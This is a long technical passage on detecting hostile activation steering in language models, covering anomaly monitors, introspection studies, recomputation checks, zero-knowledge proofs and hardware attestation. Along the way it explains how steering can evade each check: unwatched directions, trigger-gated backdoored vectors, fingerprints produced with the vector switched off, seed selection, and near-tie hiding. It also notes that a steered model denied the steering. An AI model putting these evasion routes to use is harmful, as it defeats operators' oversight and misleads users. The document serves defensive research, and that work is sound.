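The simplest measurement is the length of the activation $h$, which strong steering usually increases. A monitor can also measure the activation's component along a known direction $d$, using the dot product $h \cdot d$. For example, an unusually low value along the refusal direction during a harmful request would suggest that something is suppressing refusals.

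A modest push in a direction nobody thought to watch can escape both measurements. To catch it, the monitor can measure how far the activation is from normal data:

$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation on ordinary requests, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much activations normally vary in each direction. The distance $D$ is large when $h$ has moved in a direction where normal activations hardly vary.

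Suppose a residual stream has two numbers that average zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An activation starts at (10, 0), where $D$ is 1. Adding (5, 0) makes it 50% longer but raises $D$ only to 1.5, while adding (0, 5) makes it only 12% longer but raises $D$ to 5.1. A monitor that measured length alone would score the first change as more suspicious, although the second is much more abnormal.

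In a real model, a monitor is much less likely to detect steering if it doesn't know the direction. If activations in gpt-oss-20b followed a bell curve in all 2,880 dimensions, $D^2$ would average 2,880 on normal data, with a standard deviation of about 76. A push of five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor would catch about 9% of such pushes from a single token, whereas one that knew the direction would catch almost all of them. Averaging over a long answer would improve detection if the vector acts on many tokens.

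The normal range also differs between models. *MechAudit-40* (2026), an auditing framework for 40 kinds of attack, uses the same detector design for every model but sets the reference data and thresholds separately for each. An operator who uses approved steering vectors has to include their effects in the reference data, or the monitor will keep flagging them.

### Where and when to measure

If someone adds a vector after layer 12 of a 24-layer model, the first 12 layers have already processed the current token. A monitor at layer 8 therefore gets the same reading as in an unsteered run on the same text. Its readings may differ for later tokens, but only because the steered model has generated different text. A monitor at layer 16 picks up both the vector and its effects on layers 13 to 16. An operator who doesn't know where a vector might enter has to read several layers, including the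 last.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, studied systems in which AI agents pass cached activations to one another instead of text. On school mathematics problems, the most damaging vectors cut accuracy from 87% to 2.7% when added to one of these caches, and to 19.5% when added to an agent's own hidden states. Neither attack showed the agents any hostile text, so the operator of such a system has to monitor the caches passed between agents as well as each agent's hidden states.

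*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how a model's activations change from one layer to the next, and describes these changes as small and smooth in a normal run. A vector added between two layers should make one of these changes abrupt. Unlike some earlier monitors, the method doesn't need a trusted copy of the model running alongside.

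The monitor must also be running when the steering is active. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid a steering vector in the code that comes with models that process images and text. The code adds the vector only when a secret word appears in the input, and adds zero otherwise. Readings from a test without that word would be normal, so the researchers propose inspecting the code as well as the activations.

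### Injected vectors and false alarms

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added or subtracted a fixed random vector two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-14B. They trained a small adapter on the same model to report which they had done, and it succeeded even though the visible text contained no clue. This shows that the information is available inside the model, but the monitor had trained on that one vector. It also only had to tell adding from subtracting, so the experiment did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on runs without a vector.

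The false-alarm rate matters a great deal in a public service. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of steered requests and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. If an attacker steers 100 out of a million requests, the monitor would catch about 90 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, too many to investigate. But if the attacker steers every request, the share that raises an alarm would jump from 5% to about 90%, which the operator would notice almost immediately.

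### Correcting activations during a run

A system that can measure an unwanted change can also try to reverse it. Herbster and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the activations of honest answers from those of dishonest ones. The classifier gives a direction $d$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. For each token, the software measures $\rho = h \cdot d$ and leaves the activation alone if $\rho$ is at or above the boundary. Below it, one method clamps the activation at a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

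$$h' = h + 2\,(m - \rho)\,d$$

With a boundary of 3, a target of 6 and the mirror method's strength set to 1, the first method moves a token at 1 to 6, while the mirror method moves it to 5. The first method also moves a token at 2.9 to 6, but the mirror method moves it only to 3.1, so mirroring barely changes tokens that were nearly honest.

The experiments used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B deceptive or dismissive, then applied the corrections. At the best layers, honesty scores rose to about 62–77 out of 100 and compassion scores to about 71–78, while coherence stayed at about 87–95. Adding a fixed vector to every token also improved the scores, but it harmed general abilities more and made long conversations more repetitive. The honesty correction also worked on a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning.

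The method responds to the activation regardless of its cause, so it might also correct some hostile steering. The published tests don't establish this, because the dishonesty in them came from prompts, fine-tuning or the incentives of a game. The correction also covers only the trait it was built for, so an honesty direction may do nothing about steering toward one brand. Honesty correction worked best around layer 26 of 80, and a correction there can't undo a vector added at a later layer.

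### Training models to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when they were being steered. They made vectors for 500 concepts, such as "apple" or "courage", and added them about two-thirds of the way through each model, at the last token of the prompt. In half the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. The rest contained no vector, random noise, or a vector combined with a prompt that suggested a different concept.

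They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. They also tested five of the models on 150 factual questions, using vectors that pushed them towards a particular wrong answer:

| Model | Steering detected, before training | Steering detected, after | Concept named, after | Steered to wrong answer, before | Steered to wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
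| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in this test, but it included only 125 clean trials, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%. When the researchers varied the token at which they injected the vector, Gemma's false alarm rate was 4% to 6%.

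Detection depended strongly on the size of the push. Gemma detected none of the vectors at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Rivera and Africa explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio for a vector $v$ at strength $s$:

$$\text{SNR} = s\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,v}$$

This is the size of the push in normal standard deviations. In the earlier example, it would be 0.5 for the push (5, 0) and 5 for the push (0, 5).

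Detection also depended on the vector's direction. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors that pointed roughly the same way as its training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors, so the 95.5% figure doesn't apply to every kind of steering. The tests also used direct questions about injected thoughts, which don't come up in ordinary conversation.

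Detecting a vector did not make the models less susceptible to it. All five models in the factual test gave the targeted wrong answer more often after training. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the targeted answer.

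The training also weakened refusals. Without steering, it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B fulfilled from 1% to 23%. Under the strongest steering, the share rose from 19% to 55%. General ability suffered too, most of all in Gemma, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running Gemma's training adapter at 90% strength brought accuracy back up to 33.2% without reducing detection. An operator would therefore be unwise to deploy such a model just to detect steering.

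### One shared detection direction

Rivera and Africa also studied how one trained model, Gemma, turns many different vectors into the same report. They ran it with and without each vector and subtracted the activations at every layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}_{\text{steered}} - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}}$$

At the last layer, layer 41, these differences pointed in similar directions for all concepts, and the researchers call their average the detection direction. The differences had a cosine similarity to this direction of only about 0.2 at layer 28, where the researchers injected the vectors, and this rose steadily to about 0.75 at layer 41. The researchers describe this as rotation, although a true rotation would not change the distances between the vectors.

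A formula with one fixed matrix $A$ and one fixed vector $b$ predicted most of the change:

$$\Delta^{(41)} \approx A\,v + b$$

The formula's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the real differences on concepts the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 0.44 for a formula that only rescaled $v$. The researchers then skipped the layers in between and added the predicted difference at layer 41. The average probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 in a normal steered run. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326, so the model seems to respond to the transformed signal.

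The untrained model transforms vectors in a similar way but towards a different direction, so training seems to redirect existing processing. No small group of attention heads was necessary for detection, which suggests that many parts of the model contribute to it.

### Reports from models without this training

Anthropic had already tested whether ordinary Claude models could notice steering in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025). Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

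Opus 4.1 did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without a vector and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 answers with a vector looked like real detection. This second test is closer to an actual attack, where the prompt wouldn't mention steering.

Other researchers have repeated the main result on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". The models could apparently detect an anomaly without identifying the concept.

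These reports also depend on the question. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected many injections, it also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Neither model gave false alarms without a vector, so the odd answers came from the steering, but they show that the wording of a report is not very reliable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect steering at all. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell it to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection.

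Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual. For an operator, whether this counts as introspection matters less than how often strange but harmless prompts cause false alarms. A public service receives many such prompts, so a lack of false alarms on plain prompts is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in use.

Measurements of a model's internal activity may detect an injected vector even when the model's answer doesn't report it. In trials where the models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without a vector. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that the signal weakens in the late layers of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

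*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes features in Gemma 3 27B that make the model answer "no" by default when asked whether a vector has been injected. Other features respond to an injected vector and suppress these default features, but often not enough to change the answer. Removing the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector improved detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Models can therefore detect more than they report by default, but removing refusals would be a poor way to improve reporting in a public chatbot.

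### When the attacker can reach the detector

An attacker who can write to the activations of a running process can often also reach a monitor in that process. They may be able to change what it reads or reports, so a normal reading from that server doesn't rule out an attack. They may also be able to tamper with runtime correction, which Herbster and colleagues implemented with forward hooks. Sending the readings to another machine protects the log and the alarm threshold, but the readings still come from the compromised process. A guardrail on a separate system can at least check the text that users receive.

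A model's own report is weaker evidence still, because the steered model writes it. In one trial, Lindsey steered Opus 4.1 towards "ocean", and it replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The vector had affected the sentence that denied its presence. A vector applied only when certain subjects come up may also be inactive when someone asks the model about steering.

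These detectors are more useful when whoever caused the steering has no control over the server. A developer might load a vector that makes a model more helpful without realising that it also weakens refusals, as happened in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. A monitor on the refusal direction could reveal the shift before release. It could also catch a configuration error that reverses a vector's sign.

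A supply-chain attacker who supplies only data, such as a poisoned dataset or a backdoored autoencoder, has to choose the attack in advance and can't adjust the operator's monitor afterwards. Customers who steer through an official interface can't access the monitor either. A plugin that can run its own code is more dangerous because it may get the same access as the monitor. The operator should first load such a plugin in an isolated test system and take the readings there.

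Unless other people control the monitor, an insider who can change the serving code may be able to change the monitor too. A dishonest provider controls both and can show customers whatever readings it likes. Testing its claims requires a comparison with a run on equipment the provider doesn't control.

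## Checking the computation itself

When a weight hash matches, two methods besides behavioural monitoring can still test the run itself. A recomputation check repeats part of the run on trusted equipment and compares the results. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which code and configuration it loaded.

### Why two honest runs differ

Rerunning the same prompt on the same model on a second machine is an unreliable way to check an answer, because the results often differ even when nobody has cheated. Computers round every number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001.

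A busy server keeps changing this order. *Vosti* (2026) describes how, as the load changes, an inference engine processes a request alongside different requests, splits its prompt into pieces of different sizes, and reuses or recomputes stored results. The processor and software matter too. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking Qwen2.5 7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. One combination of software and GPU gave the two possible answers probabilities of 38% and 62%, while another gave them 56% and 44%, so the more likely answer changed.

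Operators can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the calculations. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine, have adopted this approach. The system in *Vosti* is about as fast as ordinary engines when most of the work is writing answers rather than reading prompts. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that if runs are identical to the last bit, a simple equality test settles any dispute. Rechecking an answer would then reveal any steering that had changed even one word of it.

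However, this requires the checker to have the same hardware and software as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues expect many services to keep using a mixture of GPUs and engines, so a checker has to distinguish rounding differences from tampering.

### Token-DiFR

The first method, Token-DiFR, compares the tokens in an answer with those a trusted copy of the model would have picked. Normally the two would differ by chance, because the sampler draws at random. But its random numbers are computed from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

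Many engines, including vLLM, use Gumbel-Max sampling. The software generates a random number $g(w)$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds it to the token's score $z(w)$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$w_{\text{picked}} = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[z(w) + T\,g(w)\big]$$

This gives each token the same chance of being picked as the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities does. If the provider and the checker use the same seed and settings, they add the same random numbers, so they can pick different tokens only if their scores differ.

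The checker runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the trusted copy in a single pass. This processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer would, because the GPU can work on all the tokens at once. At each position, the checker finds the token $\hat{w}$ that it would have picked and measures how far the provider's token $w^{*}$ falls short of it:

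$$\delta = \big[z(\hat{w}) + T\,g(\hat{w})\big] - \big[z(w^{*}) + T\,g(w^{*})\big]$$

The gap $\delta$ is zero when the two tokens are the same.

In the toy model, the unsteered scores for "children" and "kids" were 2 and 1, and steering changed them to 5.6 and 5.8. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9, which are added to the scores. An honest provider's totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so it writes "children". A steered model's totals are 5.9 and 6.7, so it writes "kids", and the checker records the gap of 0.4 between the honest totals. With random numbers of 1.5 and 0.2, both models would write "children", and this token would not reveal the steering.

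A single token is therefore weak evidence, so the checker limits the influence of extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold based on honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens typically match between honest runs, although the rate fell to 95% for one combination of model and software.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a detector works. It is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered system gets a higher score than one from an unaltered system. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, even on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested.

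That figure includes thresholds that would cause too many false alarms in practice. The researchers also calculated a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several types of hardware as the standard, the results were:

| Change to the system | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
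| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attention cache stored in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method couldn't detect the small temperature change in this setting because benign differences between the machines hid it. When the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. An operator who wants to catch subtle tampering should therefore check each server against a closely matched one.

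Anyone can already test a public model this way by asking the provider for answers at temperature zero, where sampling isn't random and the checker needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues did so with five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per provider. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. A provider could pass this test by steering only requests with a temperature above zero.

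### Fingerprints of activations

Tokens carry little information, since a steered model often picks the same word as an unsteered one. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations instead. Sending every activation to the checker would take too much data, so the provider multiplies each activation $h$ by a random matrix $P$ that compresses thousands of numbers into as few as two. The checker does the same with its own activation $\hat{h}$ and measures the distance between the results:

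$$\text{distance} = \lVert P\,h - P\,\hat{h} \rVert$$

Random compression of this kind roughly preserves distances if it keeps enough numbers. If someone has added $s\,d$ to the activation and nothing else differs, the two results differ by $s\,P\,d$. The checker doesn't need to know the direction $d$ in advance, because it compares each activation with the correct value for the same text. This is a big advantage over a monitor that can only compare activations with their normal range.

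The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It needs no shared seed, but the provider has to modify its software to record the fingerprints. As with any monitor inside the model, the fingerprints must come from a layer at or after the point where the steering enters.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the 128 largest values in the final layer's activation, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It turns their positions and values into a polynomial whose coefficients take up less space than the original list. The result is 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

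In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. As with the tests on outputs, the prompt result is the most relevant to steering. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds can miss smaller changes such as quantisation. Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

### How a provider can pass an activation check

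An activation fingerprint shows that the model produces certain activations when it reads a text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability". A dishonest provider can write any text, run it through the genuine model, and send the resulting fingerprints, which will match the checker's.

The researchers see less of a problem when the motive is saving money, because a provider that serves a cheaper model would also have to run the genuine one to pass the check, which cancels the saving. This doesn't deter steering. A provider that steers already has the genuine weights in memory and isn't trying to save computation, so it can write the answer with the vector on and make one quick pass with the vector off to satisfy the check.

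Token-DiFR prevents this because the words have to follow from the seed. However, an unsteered model sometimes names a given brand, so a provider that picks the seed after seeing the question could try a few until the model names the brand it wants, and the answer would still match the seed. The customer or an independent party should therefore choose the seed, or the provider should commit to it before seeing the question.

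### Rechecking answers to catch weight theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a complete monitoring system built around this kind of check. In the paper, the attacker controls the server that runs the model and wants to steal its weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. Whenever several words would be plausible, the attacker's choice can encode a few bits of the stolen data.

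A separate gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions. An isolated verification server then reruns a random sample of requests and flags tokens that are very unlikely given the seed. The scheme depends on a log that nobody can secretly alter, an uncompromised verification server, and a sample that the attacker can't predict or influence.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. At the traffic level the researchers assumed, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

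An attacker who steers a model may have the same control over the server as a thief, and Rinberg and colleagues note that their system also flags bugs and other anomalies. But its success against theft doesn't show how well it would detect steering, because a thief has to smuggle out an enormous amount of data, whereas a steering attack may only need to change one product name.

In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) show how to combine weak evidence from many answers. They found that between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless. Most honest mismatches happen where the two best tokens are nearly tied, so their method gives more weight to mismatches where the checker's choice was clear.

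It uses e-values, the running scores that also let behavioural monitors add up evidence, with one for each of seven thresholds on the gap between the top two tokens. After each response, it multiplies each score by:

$$1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the response contains a mismatch above the threshold and 0 otherwise, $q$ is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and $\lambda$ sets how much each response changes the score. With $q = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 10$, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.8, and one without it multiplies the score by 0.8. The system raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, as long as the traffic resembles the honest sample.

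The researchers tested four models with simulated streams of 250 responses. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the method detected every attack, usually within 6 to 14 responses. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict themselves to near ties. On Qwen3-32B, the method still detected these attackers when the rate of theft was moderate, after a median of 85 responses at one setting. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none of them.

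### What these checks would find in a steered run

These studies tested quantisation, altered prompts, wrong settings, sampling faults and hidden data, but none tested activation steering. There is still good reason to expect these methods to detect steering, because they all compare a run with a specification, and adding an unauthorised vector makes the run depart from it. An attacker's steering is also intended to change the model's answers, whereas quantisation is meant to preserve them.

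Steering that changes many words in every answer should therefore be easy to catch if the checker has the right seed and settings. But even very harmful steering may leave little evidence in an answer, because the checker's copy is given the provider's text up to each position. If steering makes the model name one shoe company instead of another, the name may not match, but the following sentences about comfort and price probably will, since any model would continue that way, and the checker might find only one suspicious token out of 300.

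Averaging would hide that token. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap couldn't detect the version in which the sampler picked at random between the top two tokens. A score based only on the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. An operator looking for steering should use both the average and the extreme gaps.

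Weak steering is harder to detect because it only changes close decisions, where rounding also causes most of its mismatches. In the toy model, each unit of $d$ raises the score of "kids" by 0.2 relative to "children", so a push of one unit can change the word only if "children" was ahead by less than 0.2. The thief who knows the seed hides in these near ties deliberately, but a weak vector's changes would fall there without any effort by the attacker. The failure on Qwen3-30B-A3B suggests that such steering could go undetected for hundreds of answers on some models. It might still move a brand's share of recommendations by a few percentage points, which an operator could detect by counting brands over a long period.

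Rare triggers are less of a problem here, because the checker can repeat a random sample of real requests. If the operator rechecks 1% of all answers, the chance of including at least one steered answer is 63% when the attacker steers 100 answers and 95% when the attacker steers 300. Rechecking runs at three to five times the normal speed, so rechecking 1% of the traffic should add no more than about a third of a per cent to the computing time. The attacker can't avoid the check by recognising a test prompt, since the operator chooses which answers to recheck after they have been generated. The operator can also use the log to recheck every answer on a given topic, such as shopping, although keeping the log means storing users' conversations.

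None of these checks would catch a harmful vector that the operator had unknowingly approved, because the reference run would apply it too.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation requires a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. The provider can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights, and then sends a proof with each answer. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), an accepted proof establishes that some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the declared model produce this answer from this prompt.

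An answer that depends on an undeclared steering vector would generally fail that test. But the proof protects only the steps it covers, and systems differ in which steps they leave out. If a proof covers the scores but not the sampler, for example, someone could still alter the scores just before sampling.

The main objection has been the time these proofs take. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, an early system, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B and 18 days to check the proof. This appears to be far too high, because the estimate counts a complete proof for every new token. *Sable* (2026) converts zkLLM's proving time to 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token. For a model with 13 billion weights, that agrees with the published time of 803 seconds only if one proof covers about 2,048 tokens. Proving then takes about 0.4 seconds per token.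 Checking is also much faster than the estimate suggests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.36 seconds to check a zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the proving time of published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. In the two systems that report a comparison, proving takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. *Sable* proves 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it runs on a faster GPU, but it doesn't yet keep the weights secret. Proofs are now practical for occasional audits, but hardly for every answer from a public chatbot.

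Some systems save work by proving only part of the run. In a test from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider split the computation into 163 pieces and proved five of them. The customer could check the result in 46 seconds without the weights, but producing the answer and proof took 13.9 hours, almost all of it spent running the model in a form suitable for proving. If steering affected only one piece and the five were chosen at random, a single proof would have a 3% chance of including the steered piece.

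### How attestation works

Attestation doesn't repeat the calculation. It gives evidence about the software that did it, starting with a measured boot. Before a component runs, the system hashes it and combines that hash with a running total $m$ in protected hardware:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H\big(m_{\text{old}},\, H(\text{component})\big)$$

Software can add to the total but can't set it to an arbitrary value, so changing, adding or reordering components produces a different total. The chip signs the total with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. A customer checks the signature and compares the total with the value for the approved software.

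This would be of little use if someone could alter the software in memory afterwards. To prevent that, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run the service in a confidential virtual machine, so the host computer's administrators can't read or change its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU, including the activations, so someone who controls only the host can't write a steering vector into the running model. Many companies already offer models in such environments, and according to *πCreds* (2026), many workloads run almost as fast as without the protection.

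An Nvidia H100 GPU's report attests its start-up code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode (*PAL\*M*, 2026). The report doesn't identify the model, so evidence about the weights has to come from the measured software. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested software includes the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and a loader checks the files against these hashes before it lets vLLM start. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the result to the signed evidence.

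The evidence also has to be tied to the customer's request. Otherwise a provider could show an attestation from a clean server and send the answer from a steered one. *KNOX* (2026) addresses this by putting hashes of the weights, the input and the output in one record with the GPU's attestation. A steered run can have the same weights and input, so even such a record rules out steering only if the measured code prevents it.

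Camargo therefore proposes a record that also covers the runtime policy, meaning any activation changes, score changes and filters. With $W$ for the weights, the signed record is:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(W),\, H(I),\, H(S),\, H(C),\, t\big)$$

Here $K$ is the signing key, $I$ the runtime policy, $S$ the sampler's configuration, $C$ the measured serving code, and $t$ the time. The attacker described by Hashmi and colleagues installs a forward hook, which leaves the weights and sampler unchanged, so $H(W)$ and $H(S)$ would match. A hook in the serving code would change $H(C)$, and a different vector in the declared policy would change $H(I)$. Camargo's proposal has no working implementation, but the systems above already provide several of its parts.

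### Changes after measurement and harmful approvals

A measurement taken at launch can't cover code or vectors that arrive later. If the approved server lets customers send vectors with their requests, or loads plugins while it runs, the steering can change without changing the record. *Attestable Audit* reduces this gap by continuing to measure files after launch and logging the results. A stricter operator can build a server that refuses all unlisted files and has no steering interface.

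Neither measure covers an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program and changes its memory from inside. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for CPUs and GPUs, which records the path a program takes through its instructions. This record might expose an injected hook but might not expose a changed vector, since a server that normally adds a vector of zeros would follow the same path after someone replaced the zeros.

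Attestation, like a file signature, doesn't help when the approved configuration is itself harmful, as it would be with the brand-promoting plugin that Yan and colleagues built. If a dishonest provider publishes only the hash of its policy, customers learn that the policy hasn't changed, but not what it does. Camargo recommends that independent auditors examine the policy behind the hash and that a tamper-evident log record every change to it.

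### Attacks on the hardware

The signed record is only as trustworthy as the chip's key. *πCreds* notes that researchers have extracted attestation keys by placing equipment between a processor and its memory, and that an attacker with such a key can sign false statements. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists several published attacks through the memory hardware, including TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM.

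Manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks, and neither does *PAL\*M*. That may be reasonable for a company renting servers from a large cloud provider, since a physical attack would require the provider's staff to tamper with the machines. It is a serious gap if the provider itself is the suspect, because it owns the machines and can take as long as it likes.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovers the secret from which AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret could make outdated, vulnerable firmware appear up to date. Customers should therefore check the processor's generation as well as the signature, and treat attestation as strong evidence rather than proof.

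### Cost, access and coverage

| Method | Access the checker needs | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, sampling code and seed | One fast pass per rechecked answer | Word choices, but weak steering may look like rounding |
| Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt and the provider's fingerprints | One fast pass, plus usually a few bytes per token | Activations up to the recorded layer, if the provider reports them honestly |
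| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and a commitment to the weights | About 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of proving per token | Every step inside the proof |
| Attestation | The signed record and a list of approved hashes | Special hardware, often with little slowdown | Software and files that the system measures, if the hardware is sound |

An operator has what the first two methods need and can start with Token-DiFR, which requires no change to the model's software if the engine already accepts seeds. Customers of an open model can do the same if the provider discloses its prompt format and sampling code. Customers of a closed model must rely on proofs, attestation or an auditor with access to the weights.

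Combining recomputation with attestation could give those customers better evidence. *EigenAI* runs its verification inside protected hardware, which decrypts the data it needs and erases its secrets afterwards. A provider could let an independent party operate such a verifier without revealing its weights. The provider would then have to defeat the verifier's hardware protection to hide steering that the recomputation would otherwise reveal.
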